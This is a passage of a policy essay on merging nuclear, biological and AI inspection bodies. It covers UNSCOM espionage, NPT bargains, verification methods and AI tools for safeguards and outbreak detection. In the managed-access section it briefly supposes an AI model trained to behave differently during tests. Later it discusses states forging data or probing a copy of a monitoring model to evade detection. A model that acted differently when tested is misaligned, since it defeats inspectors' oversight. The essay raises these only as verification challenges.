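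The institution would need a rule, agreed before any inspection, on who decides such cases and how quickly. A sensible rule might let the inspector report at once to a small group with the necessary clearances. That group could then send other developers only an instruction, such as "block requests for improved centrifuge rotors". The instruction would still reveal some information, but less than sharing the design would.

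### How intelligence services used UNSCOM

Governments would also worry that inspectors might pass their secrets to foreign spies. This happened with UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq's weapons programs. UNSCOM depended on governments for inspectors, and also for intelligence, because Iraq was hiding things that the commission could not find alone.

*US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) reported in January 1999 that American agents had worked under UN cover to eavesdrop on the units that guarded Saddam Hussein. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment to intercept coded radio messages, but said that UNSCOM had asked for it. Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* explains that the Americans gave UNSCOM's leaders the information relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. They argued that Iraq was to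 blame, because the same organizations protected both the regime and the illegal weapons. This is partly right, since nobody could have listened for information about one without hearing about the other. But according to the original reports, the information also helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998.

In another operation, American technicians set up equipment in 1996 to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, recounts a *Washington Post* report that the technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept military communications. UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, and the intercepted information had nothing to do with its work. Vest and Madsen (1999) allege that France and Russia also used inspectors as spies.

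These reports appeared after Iraq had stopped the inspections, and they made it very hard for UNSCOM's supporters to argue that Iraq should let it back in. A UN panel recommended that UNSCOM employ its own inspectors wherever possible and use monitoring only for the purposes the Security Council had set. UNMOVIC adopted the first of these reforms, and Hans Blix insisted that governments could give it intelligence but should get none in return.

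These reforms would also help an AI inspectorate, but the temptation to spy would be greater. Spies in Iraq learned about one country's army and security services, whereas an inspector who visited the leading American and Chinese AI companies might learn training methods that a rival could use within weeks.

### Managed access

The OPCW has the most developed rules for letting inspectors check a site while protecting its secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host of a challenge inspection may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to choose rooms at random instead of visiting all of them. It may restrict the analysis of a sample to whether certain chemicals are present, so that inspectors don't learn the recipe for a commercial product. If the host limits access in these ways, it must make every reasonable effort to address the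 inspectors' concerns by other means.

States have only rehearsed challenge inspections, but the OPCW protects secrets in its routine work too. Its staff sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave, and a special commission handles disputes over leaks.

An AI company could similarly let inspectors question a model on the company's own computers, without copying the weights or seeing customers' conversations. This would work well for a test with a fixed list of questions, much as chemical inspectors can work from a list of banned substances. It would work less well if inspectors suspected the company had trained the model to behave differently during tests, since they might then need to examine the model's training records.

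### Confirming a fact without seeing the data

Some technical methods let an inspector check a claim while learning almost nothing else. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed one for nuclear warheads in 2014. An inspector wants to know whether a warhead is real by comparing it with another that both sides accept as genuine, but the owner will not reveal the design. Neutrons pass through each warhead into a grid of detectors. If the genuine warhead would add p counts to a particular detector, the owner secretly loads that detector with N − p counts beforehand. After the test it shows:

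(N − p) + p = N

Every detector shows the same number, apart from random variation, so the inspector learns that the warheads match but not what is inside them. To pass off a fake, the owner would have to load the two sets of detectors differently, so the inspector decides at random which set goes with which warhead. A cheating owner has a one in two chance of escaping detection each time, and about a one in 1,000 chance of escaping ten times in a row. Princeton researchers later tested the idea on arrangements of metal cubes.

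An AI company could use cryptography to prove that a particular model gave certain answers without revealing the model's weights. Such proofs have so far required much more computing than running the model, which makes them impractical for long tests of frontier models. Confidential computing needs less computing than these proofs. It runs the test on protected hardware, so that the inspector cannot see the weights and the company cannot see the questions. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that keeping sensitive data hidden in this way throughout a research project is an unsolved problem and may be impossible.

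These methods also work only for questions that both sides have agreed on in advance. While asking about viruses, the biologist in the example found a nuclear problem that a test returning only "pass" or "fail" on biology would have missed.

### What compartments cost

An all-hazards institution could show each staff member only the information their job requires. Suppose it has 400 technical staff, of whom 15 per cent may see nuclear weapons data, 25 per cent may see AI companies' secrets and 20 per cent may see the most sensitive biological data. If the three permissions are unrelated, about 15 people have both nuclear and AI permissions, and only about three can discuss all three subjects freely. The institution could clear more people for everything, but each of them would be a very attractive target for a foreign intelligence service.

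This undermines one of the main reasons for a merger, which was to let specialists compare what they know. Specialists in different compartments could still exchange warnings and conclusions, as separate organizations already can, but they could not check one another's reasoning. American nuclear specialists tested Anthropic's models in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic says the specialists wrote their list of warning signs at a level of secrecy that let the company's engineers read it. The two sides tested the resulting filter on invented conversations because the company had to protect its users' real ones. The filter later flagged some harmless discussions of Middle East news, which the invented conversations had not prepared it for.

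A merger might still simplify administration. One institution could vet people once, use the same secrecy labels for every hazard and keep a list of who may receive what, which would have been useful in the H5N1 dispute. But separate bodies could also agree on common labels and recognize one another's vetting, and they would have fewer connected networks to defend. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* already identifies connected networks as a problem in the links between AI companies and American nuclear laboratories.

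Merging could also lead officials to apply the strictest rules to everything, since employees are much more likely to get into trouble for revealing a secret than for withholding a useful fact. This would do the most harm in biology, where doctors and vaccine developers need to share data within days. It would be safer to let each body keep its own rules and allow a small liaison group, perhaps a dozen people vetted by all the main governments, to see information from all of them. Even that would be difficult, because the United States and China would each have to accept people the other trusted.

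## The nonproliferation bargain and unequal access to AI

Most countries would have nobody in such a liaison group and no frontier AI of their own to keep secret. They would mostly use models built elsewhere and would want something in return for accepting limits on building their own. Some people who favour an "IAEA for AI" therefore look to the exchange in the NPT, which has lasted 56 years. But many of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons think the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the exchange.

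### What the NPT's parties promised

The NPT, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries had done so. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons.

- Articles I and II forbid the five to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. Everyone else promises not to make or receive them.
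- Article III requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The five have no such duty.
- Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" of every party to peaceful nuclear energy. Countries that can help others with it must cooperate in doing so.
- Article V promises cheap access to peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use for digging canals and harbours.
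- Article VI obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament.

The countries without nuclear weapons have much more precise duties. Those that were original members had to start negotiating safeguards agreements within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and bring them into force within 18 months of starting. Article VI sets no deadline for disarmament and provides for no inspectors, and any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto an amendment to tighten it.

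The states without nuclear weapons had some leverage at first, because the parties had to decide after 25 years whether to renew the treaty. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. In return, the states without nuclear weapons got a set of disarmament principles and a resolution calling for a zone in the Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. No such zone exists, and the 2015 review conference failed because of a dispute about it.

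### The record on each side

More countries have forgone nuclear weapons than most people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do now. South Africa dismantled six bombs before joining the treaty in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. The treaty is only part of the reason, since American military protection gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb.

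North Korea joined the Nonproliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. India, Israel and Pakistan built nuclear weapons without ever joining, and India eventually got much of what the treaty offers its members. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted India from their rule that customers must put all their nuclear sites under safeguards. This may have been sensible diplomacy, but it let a country outside the treaty keep its weapons and still buy reactors.

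The peaceful benefits have been modest. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme of about €129 million, spread over some 150 countries, comes to less than €1 million each. Article V of the Nonproliferation Treaty promised states without nuclear weapons the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, but no state received one, and in 1996 governments negotiated a test ban that would forbid them. Governments could repeat this mistake in an AI treaty if they promised a particular product that turned out to be useless.

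On disarmament, the world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and an estimated 12,187 in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute. That is a fall of more than 80 per cent, but it came mostly from the end of the Cold War and from agreements between Washington and Moscow. The last of these agreements, New START, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. SIPRI expects the total to start rising soon, because the United States and Russia are dismantling old warheads more slowly while new ones enter service faster. China has about 620 warheads and is adding more faster than any other country. In March, President Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal and said France would stop publishing its size.

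This was the background to the 2026 Review Conference, where the parties dropped AI from the draft text and then failed to adopt the draft because of Iran. Arms Control Today reports that the five nuclear-weapon states, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from it. An early version had included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle these states to keep their weapons indefinitely. According to the United Nations, the final version dropped that principle and a reference to a successor to New START.

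Ireland, speaking also for Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, complained that countries without nuclear weapons had been flexible and the nuclear-weapon states had not. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the five nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to assume others would keep their promises regardless. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames their resistance to serious talks. Wilfred Wan's *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (2026) argues that the dispute over Iran obscured the draft's own weaknesses. *A Broken Bargain* (2026), an essay for the British think tank BASIC, warns that countries increasingly treat non-proliferation and disarmament as separate obligations, when each was supposed to be given in exchange for the other.

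So far the resentment has damaged conferences more than inspections. Only North Korea has announced that it is leaving the treaty, and members without nuclear weapons still benefit when their neighbours do not have them. An AI agreement would offer the same benefit only if its members saw frontier AI in a neighbouring country as a danger to them, but many governments see it mainly as an economic opportunity.

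### An AI exchange on the same lines

In an AI version of the NPT, the United States and China would share the benefits of frontier AI and accept limits on how they develop it. Other countries would agree not to train frontier models, and inspectors would check both sides. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" includes some of these terms. Hatz notes the criticism that such clubs of advanced countries could deepen the division between rich and poor, as critics say the nuclear regime has done.

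The NPT's history suggests that an AI agreement should set deadlines for the limits on the leading countries and have inspectors check compliance from the start. The agreement should also expire unless its members renew it, so that countries without frontier AI keep the kind of leverage that non-nuclear states gave up in 1995, when the NPT's members extended it indefinitely.

Existing proposals for sharing AI mostly concern what the leading countries might offer, and say less about what the others would renounce.

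Computing power is the most popular offer. Xinhua reports that participants at November's summit in Barbados proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of AI chips. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) outlines a similar framework, with regional centres, multilingual datasets, and a voluntary trust fund or system of credits. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) instead proposes coalitions of countries that pool their own computing power to depend less on the two AI superpowers.

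These pools would also need safeguards. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A regional pool of 10,000 H100 chips could serve hospitals and universities, but it could also train a frontier model in under ten months, using 10²⁶ operations. If the recipients had promised not to train such models, inspectors would have to read the pool's job logs.

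Access to finished models is cheaper to provide and easier to supervise, since the developer keeps the weights, but the supplier can withdraw it. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), from a network of think tanks that advises the G7, proposes binding access rights and clauses guaranteeing continuity of service. Such a clause would be hard to enforce against the American government, which interrupted even British testers' access for a few weeks this autumn.

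Countries could also share revenue. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, for example, a country that extracts oil or minerals from its seabed more than 200 nautical miles from its coast must eventually share up to 7 per cent of the value with other countries. One per cent of Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would be about $680 million a year, more than four times the size of the IAEA's technical cooperation programme. But divided among the more than 6 billion people in low- and middle-income countries, it would be about 10 cents each. The money would do more good if it paid for something specific, such as institutes that can test models.

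### What Barbados and other countries want

Governments that lack frontier AI have asked for protection from it as well as a share of it. At the Barbados summit, an interviewer asked Prime Minister Mia Mottley whether an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models in an emergency. According to allAfrica, she said yes to both and wanted the kill switch to be a condition of sale. She also complained that small states often have no say in rules that affect them.

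A switch controlled by the buyer is a reasonable request and fairly cheap to provide. It would protect Barbados from a faulty model used by its own banks, but not from an agent that attacked from abroad. Barbados would need people who could detect and stop such an attack. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said before the summit that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues.

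An AI agreement could offer countries without frontier AI help against AI-enabled attacks. The NPT did not directly offer a comparable benefit, but many countries without nuclear weapons relied on an ally's for protection. Developers might, for example, give countries without frontier AI early access to models that find software flaws and provide staff to help fix the flaws. Such help would also protect the donors, because an attacker can use a poorly defended network in one country to reach another.

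The UN's scientific panel reported in November that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. It recommended that countries test models in their own languages. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* suggests that countries with similar needs meet in small groups, which could also start joint safety projects.

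Little of this is compatible with an NPT-style renunciation. According to Xinhua, Mottley wanted each country to be free to decide how it develops, tests and uses AI. The summit's participants also supported keeping frontier models under human control. They seem to want rules that apply to dangerous models wherever they are built, rather than a permanent ban on some countries building models.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

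Nuclear power supplies about 9 per cent of the world's electricity, and a country can do without it. A country can also give up nuclear weapons without giving up reactors, or even uranium enrichment, which Japan and Brazil carry out under safeguards. The dangerous and useful applications of AI are harder to separate, because the model that might help someone make a virus can also write software and tutor children. Suppose doing without the best AI reduced a country's growth from 3 per cent a year to 2 per cent. After 20 years its economy would be about 18 per cent smaller than it would otherwise have been, and a technical cooperation programme would be unlikely to make up the difference.

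However, a country that promised only not to train frontier models could still use models trained elsewhere. Most countries cannot afford to train one, so they would give up little for now. Countries that could plausibly catch up, such as France, India, Japan and South Korea, would give up much more. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) urges countries in this position to pool their resources and build frontier AI together. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. An AI bargain would most need the countries that could catch up to join, much as the NPT needed West Germany and Sweden, but these countries also have the strongest reasons to refuse.

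Open-weight models also make the bargain less attractive. A nuclear supplier can refuse to sell reactor fuel, but nobody can take back published weights. If the best free models are only months behind the best commercial ones, privileged access to the commercial models gives a country only a few months' advantage. The leading countries would have more to offer in chips, electricity and trained people, which remain scarce. Open weights also give poorer countries much of AI's value without any treaty, so an agreement that stopped developers from publishing them would have to make up for that loss before it left those countries better off.

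The NPT divided countries by whether they had exploded a nuclear device, which is a definite event and hard to hide. AI has no equivalent event. A cut-off based on training compute would go out of date within a few years, and one based on test scores would change with every new model. Announcing a future cut-off would be worse, because every country that hoped to qualify would hurry to train a large model before the deadline.

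An AI agreement could also be fairer because it has no natural cutoff date. Its founders could open the privileged group to any country whose developers met the same safety conditions, whenever they met them. India cannot become a recognized nuclear-weapon state without an amendment to the NPT, but it could become a licensed AI state by passing inspection. The privilege would then depend on conduct, which is easier to defend than a permanent right based on being early. The leading countries might try to set conditions that nobody else could meet, so other countries would need to help write them.

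### Biological weapons, virus samples and vaccines

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons for everyone, so it avoids the NPT's two classes of state. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, before the negotiations finished. In Article X, members promise the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for peaceful biology, in words very similar to the NPT's.

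The Biological Weapons Convention sets the same rules for all its members, but export controls still cause resentment. The Australia Group, an informal group of about 40 mostly rich countries, coordinates controls on exports of pathogens and equipment such as fermenters. Some developing countries say this breaks the promise in Article X to share materials and technology for peaceful purposes. The group's members reply that the convention also forbids them to help anyone make biological weapons, and that they refuse very few sales. Both sides have a point, and because the convention has no inspectors, a buyer has no good way to prove that its purposes are peaceful.

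Countries at the WHO argue about a different exchange, in which those with outbreaks supply virus samples and hope to receive vaccines. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu after learning that an Australian company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. The dispute led to a WHO framework for pandemic flu in 2011. Vaccine makers that use the WHO's flu network now pay half its running costs, about $28 million a year, and sign contracts to supply vaccines or other help in a pandemic.

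The 2025 Pandemic Agreement would extend this idea to other diseases. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20 per cent of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO and donate at least half of that. Poorer countries want firm contracts before they send anything, while countries with large drug industries worry that heavy obligations will discourage companies from taking part. Once a laboratory puts a virus's genetic sequence online, companies can often start work without the sample, so the country that found the virus loses much of its leverage. Open weights similarly reduce the leverage of a frontier model's owner.

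### Three bargains in one institution

An all-hazards institution would have to run all these exchanges at once, and their terms are very different.

| | Nuclear | Biology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may have the dangerous thing? | Five countries, under the NPT | Nobody may have the weapons; anyone may study pathogens | No treaty yet; a few companies have frontier models |
| What would other countries give? | Renunciation and inspections | Virus samples | Perhaps a promise not to train frontier models |
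| What would they get? | Civil technology and a promise of disarmament | Equipment, training and vaccines | Computing power, access to models, help with testing |
| What do they complain about? | Too little disarmament | Export controls and unaffordable vaccines | Dependence on foreign companies |

Negotiating over AI and biological hazards together could help poorer countries get access to AI. They have little that AI companies need, but their doctors are often the first to see a new virus, and rich countries want samples quickly. Poorer countries could offer prompt samples in return for computing power and AI tools for designing vaccines. This would be a good trade because the tools would make the samples more useful to everyone, including the country that sent them.

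The same leverage could be dangerous in an emergency. If infections were doubling every three days, a two-week dispute over AI chips would let an outbreak grow about 25-fold before anyone received a sample. Indonesia withheld samples in a dispute over vaccines for the same disease, a more closely related issue than AI chips.

Adding nuclear weapons to the institution's mandate would bring in an older grievance over disarmament, with no obvious trade to settle it. Many of the governments that feel cheated over disarmament would also be voting on AI. The United States and China are the only countries with both frontier AI and recognized nuclear status. Russia might expect its nuclear status to count in AI too, and India would be very unlikely to accept a second treaty that put it in the lower tier.

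The 2026 Review Conference is an example of how such disputes spread. When it was clear that the parties would not adopt the whole document, the American delegation proposed adopting the paragraphs on improving future reviews, which had nothing to do with Iran, as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia rejected the proposal and China objected to taking part of a package on its own, so the conference did not adopt those paragraphs either. An institution that put uranium, viruses and AI in one package would give its members many more opportunities to block agreement on one subject because of a dispute over another.

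Separate bodies limit what a government with a grievance can block, although it can still bring a grievance from one body into another. The WHO and an AI agency could arrange the exchange of samples for AI tools by contract, without involving the nuclear regime. The contract should require countries to keep sending samples during an outbreak even if they believe the other side has broken its promises, and an arbitrator should decide compensation afterwards.

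## AI as a tool for inspection and disease surveillance

The AI tools that poorer countries might accept in return for virus samples could also help inspectors. Nuclear inspectors, disease trackers and any future auditors of data centres would all have more images, documents and measurements than they could review. Sharing a technical service may be the best practical reason to combine these institutions, because some of the tools already work and the Biological Weapons Convention's tiny support unit will probably never have its own.

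### Cameras, satellites and declarations

If each of the IAEA's nearly 1,400 cameras took a picture every ten minutes, they would produce over 70 million pictures a year, almost all of them showing nothing of interest.

Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, is introducing a tool that picks out the pictures worth checking. *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that the tool can cut the events that inspectors review by hand in a six-month period from 700 to 11. The centre, which built the tool, says it still spots everything that matters, but gives no figure for missed events. That figure is more important than the time saved, because a tool can also shorten the review by missing events that inspectors need to see.

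*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes how inspectors can train models to find relevant surveillance pictures. Objects and activities differ so much between plants that inspectors train a separate model for each camera and each area of interest. An existing vision model does most of the image processing, and a small classifier learns from the inspectors' labels which pictures are relevant. The software also selects which pictures inspectors should label, so they label fewer of them. A model trained on one fuel pond would be useless for monitoring racks of AI chips, but the same software might be able to train a model for that purpose.

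The IAEA has a similar tool. By mid-2025 it had authorized the tool at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan, out of more than 1,300 locations under safeguards, according to the agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). The agency also plans to add the Joint Research Centre's tool to its review software.

The agency routinely uses satellite images. It acquired 556 in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), and more than 2,800 in 2025, according to Xinhua. Software can compare two images of the same site and mark changes, such as a new building. But Parada and colleagues point out that developers have few labelled examples to train it on, partly because there have been few secret nuclear sites.

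The IAEA also uses AI to process text. Its software collects news, scientific papers and trade data from the internet, and machine learning helps sort them before an analyst decides what is relevant. Another system reads declarations that arrive on paper, which saves typing. The safeguards department also has a chatbot built on an offline language model, but the agency describes its use as administrative support.

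More ambitious uses are still experimental. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) used a training exercise to test tools that let people search surveillance pictures by typing a description. The software processed the pictures overnight. None of these systems decides whether a country is cheating, and the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), a summary of an expert workshop, rules out letting AI even recommend such a conclusion.

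### Outbreak alerts and sewage

The WHO's main outbreak-detection system, Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources, is in daily use. It scans news sites and other public sources in many languages, groups reports of the same event and shows them to analysts in more than 100 countries. Its main advantage is speed, because governments often report outbreaks late and the WHO has long received most of its first reports of outbreaks from unofficial sources.

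On 31 December 2019 the system picked up a report of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan. It was fast, but the report was a post by ProMED, a disease-alert service run by people, and Wuhan's doctors had already been seeing patients for weeks. Better software would not have helped much, because the early cases were not public. The system's miss rate is also hard to measure, because nobody has a complete list of outbreaks to compare with its alerts.

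Indirect data can also mislead. Google once tried to track influenza through web searches, and in the winter of 2012–13 its estimate of flu-related doctor visits reached about twice the official US figure.

Many countries monitor wastewater for known viruses. Laboratories found poliovirus in London's sewage in 2022, although nobody there had been diagnosed with polio. In San Diego, researchers who sequenced the coronavirus in sewage detected new variants up to 14 days before tests on patients did. This method copies the genetic material of a chosen virus before reading it, so it would miss a virus that nobody was looking for.

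Finding an unknown or engineered virus requires sequencing everything in the sample, and programmes that do this are mostly pilots. Suppose that when 1 per cent of a city is infected, one genetic fragment in ten million in its sewage comes from the new virus. A laboratory that read a billion fragments would expect to see about 100 from the virus. If only 0.01 per cent of the city were infected, it would expect to see one, with a 37 per cent chance of seeing none. AI could help recognize a strange fragment, but only if that fragment was among those read. More sequencing would therefore improve early warning more than a better model would.

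These systems also do little to verify the BWC. They could reveal a pathogen after an escape or attack, but a well-contained secret laboratory would put nothing into the sewage. They would be more useful for working out who was responsible, which *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats as part of deterrence.

### The American proposal for the BWC

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". The proposal was surprising because the United States had opposed verification mechanisms for the convention for more than two decades. Responsible Statecraft reports that Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov immediately endorsed the idea.

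The speech did not explain what the system would examine or who would run it. The Trench called the proposal thin in the title of its response, *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2025). Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised the convention's members to spend less time analysing the details and more time using the political opening. That was good advice, since such openings are rare.

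The convention's working group has not yet agreed on any verification system, with or without AI. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that the August session made progress mainly on a proposed science and technology mechanism, including details such as its reporting schedule. Members were still arguing about controls on transfers of biological materials and had five negotiating days left to finish the group's final report.

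An AI system for the Biological Weapons Convention could usefully translate members' annual reports on their laboratories and compare them with scientific papers, company records and equipment purchases. But many members do not submit these reports, and the convention has no inspectors to follow up a suspicion.

### Ten violators among 10,000 laboratories

The lack of inspectors would be a serious problem even if an AI tool were very accurate. Suppose 10,000 laboratories worldwide could make a biological weapon and ten are violating the BWC. Suppose also that the tool catches 95 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest.

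| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Other laboratories | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| All | 109.4 | 9,890.6 | 10,000 |

The tool gives about ten true alarms and 100 false ones. The chance that a flagged laboratory is a violator is:

9.5 / 109.4 = 8.7 per cent

So about 11 of every 12 accusations based on the tool alone would be false. The tool misclassifies only a small share of either guilty or innocent laboratories, but there are 999 innocent laboratories for every guilty one.

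This would badly damage relations between states. An innocent government would have to prove that it was not hiding a weapons programme, perhaps by revealing commercial or military secrets. A guilty government could point out, correctly, that most flagged laboratories had done nothing wrong. If the full list of flagged laboratories became public, each government could publicize the alarms in rival countries and dismiss those in its own.

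Running the tool every year could make the problem of false alarms worse. If its errors were independent from one year to the next, it would wrongly flag about 950 innocent laboratories, nearly 10 per cent of them, at least once in a decade. If it made the same errors every year, the number would stay near 100, but those laboratories would be under suspicion every year.

The same tool would be very useful for deciding where to send inspectors. About one in 12 flagged laboratories would be a violator, compared with about one in 1,000 chosen at random. Inspecting every flagged laboratory would take about 109 visits, which is manageable, since the OPCW was making 241 industrial inspections a year before the Covid-19 pandemic. If the inspectors were as accurate as the tool and their mistakes were unrelated to its mistakes, they would confirm about nine violators and wrongly accuse only one laboratory.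 A second AI tool would not be an adequate substitute for the inspectors, because it would probably rely on the same reports as the first and make many of the same mistakes.

The IAEA has a routine for investigating anomalies before it accuses a state of a violation. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that when inspectors find a significant anomaly, the agency normally begins by asking the state to clarify it. It can then request more information, repeat its measurements or ask for access beyond what it usually has. This gives a government the chance to correct an innocent mistake before it becomes a diplomatic dispute. The BWC has no comparable routine, so if an AI tool flagged anomalies, there would be no good way to resolve them.

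The 95 per cent figure is also generous, because nobody could measure it. Euratom can test its camera software against footage that inspectors have already reviewed. Developers of a tool for the BWC would have only a handful of confirmed secret weapons programmes to learn from, most of them decades old. Even if the tool caught ten out of ten known violators in a test, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 74 per cent, because a tool with that rate would still catch all ten about 5 per cent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

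### Explanations and forgeries

In the Asilomar principle on monitoring, Berke and colleagues accept that AI may significantly improve verification, but insist that it must not weaken existing standards for explainability, objectivity, validity, the origin of data or human accountability. They also want AI to protect privacy and sensitive information.

These standards are much easier to meet for some tools than for others. If software flags 20 seconds of video, an inspector can check the footage without knowing how the software chose it. But if a model combines thousands of papers and purchase records into a score for a laboratory, an inspector would have to repeat much of the work to check it. The IAEA's workshop warned that AI systems cannot always explain their outputs and that language models inevitably produce some plausible but false answers. A sensible rule would let an inspectorate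 use an AI finding against a state only if a person can establish the same fact from the original evidence.

Without such a rule, accused governments will easily be able to reply that inspectors are just following an AI system. Rafael Grossi has already had to deny that the IAEA blindly follows a mysterious AI platform. Citizen Portal quotes him explaining that AI filters and orders information, while inspectors draw the conclusions.

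States could also feed false data to the tools. Parada and colleagues warn that a government might use AI to forge satellite images to hide its own activities or incriminate someone else. Such forgery predates AI. A Swedish agency once edited aerial photographs to show trees and fields in place of a government organization's headquarters. Inspectors can protect themselves by buying images from several suppliers and using cameras that sign each picture electronically. Open sources are harder to protect because anyone can publish a false article, and a language model can write thousands.

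A state with a copy of the monitoring model could test deceptions on it until one worked. The Asilomar principle therefore requires inspectorates to protect their models so that the models do not help proliferators avoid detection. Open-weight models are risky for inspection because a government could download the same model that the inspectors started from. But inspectors who use a commercial model depend on the company that owns it.

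### Suppliers that are also regulated

An inspectorate that relied on one of the leading American companies could suddenly lose access to new models, as British testers did this autumn. A supplier could also change a model without telling its users, so that two inspections a year apart were no longer comparable.

The IAEA avoids some of these risks by running its chatbot offline, but it is short of money for new tools. According to its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the regular budget covers inspections, while improvements depend increasingly on voluntary contributions. AI is one of the safeguards department's six strategic initiatives, and another would explore a fund through which private companies could donate money, services or equipment.

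NEI Magazine's *Atomic Canyon inks AI deal with IAEA* describes a partnership that lets an American start-up use the agency's data to refine its AI models. The data is unclassified information, such as publications, so the partnership seems harmless. A similar deal involving safeguards data would be much more dangerous, because it might teach a company's model what inspectors look for.

These arrangements create only a limited conflict of interest at the IAEA because it does not regulate AI companies. The conflict would be greater at an all-hazards institution, which would regulate them. Suppose it used one company's model to read nuclear declarations and disease reports, and its AI inspectors then found that the model was unsafe. Suspending the model would interrupt the institution's monitoring of uranium and outbreaks, so officials would have a strong reason to delay suspending it, and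 the company would know this. Rival developers might also object to a competitor's model reading their chips' activity logs.

The institution could reduce the conflict by keeping two suppliers and testing every replacement in advance. It could also use small models built for one task. The IAEA's workshop found that these can be more transparent than large models and sometimes perform better. But the institution would still have to manage a conflict that separate bodies mostly avoid.

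### A laboratory that several bodies can use

Separate institutions can share tools. Euratom and the IAEA answer to different governing bodies, yet the paper on the camera tool has 16 authors, including four from the Commission department that runs Euratom's inspections and six from the IAEA. The Joint Research Centre also helped the WHO build its outbreak-detection system, so one laboratory already serves both nuclear inspectors and disease trackers. Dozens of UN organizations buy computing services from a centre that the UN, its development programme and the WHO founded in 1971.

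A common laboratory for all the hazards could do four things.

- Build software for translating documents, comparing satellite images and training camera models.
- Test each tool on cases with known answers, and publish its rates of missed violations and false alarms.
- Attack the tools with forged images and documents before a hostile government does.
- Keep secure computers on which small bodies could run models they could not afford themselves.

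Each body would keep its own data, choose how many false alarms to tolerate and decide how to respond to alarms. The laboratory could send its software to the inspectors instead of collecting confidential footage. To keep the conflict of interest fairly small, the laboratory's staff should not license AI companies.

One further benefit of a full merger would be the ability to combine confidential records. A country secretly working on several kinds of weapons might buy from the same suppliers for all of them, as Iraq did, and one body that saw every record might notice sooner. But that body would need permission to move data between regimes, which states have good reasons to refuse. The laboratory could look for the same patterns in public trade data without that permission.

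Governments might also find a technical project easier to accept than a new authority. Alvira (2026), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, argues that technical uses of AI, such as supporting safeguards, could encourage limited cooperation even where AI in nuclear command is too contentious. This is plausible, although a laboratory that helps to identify violators will soon be drawn into political disputes.

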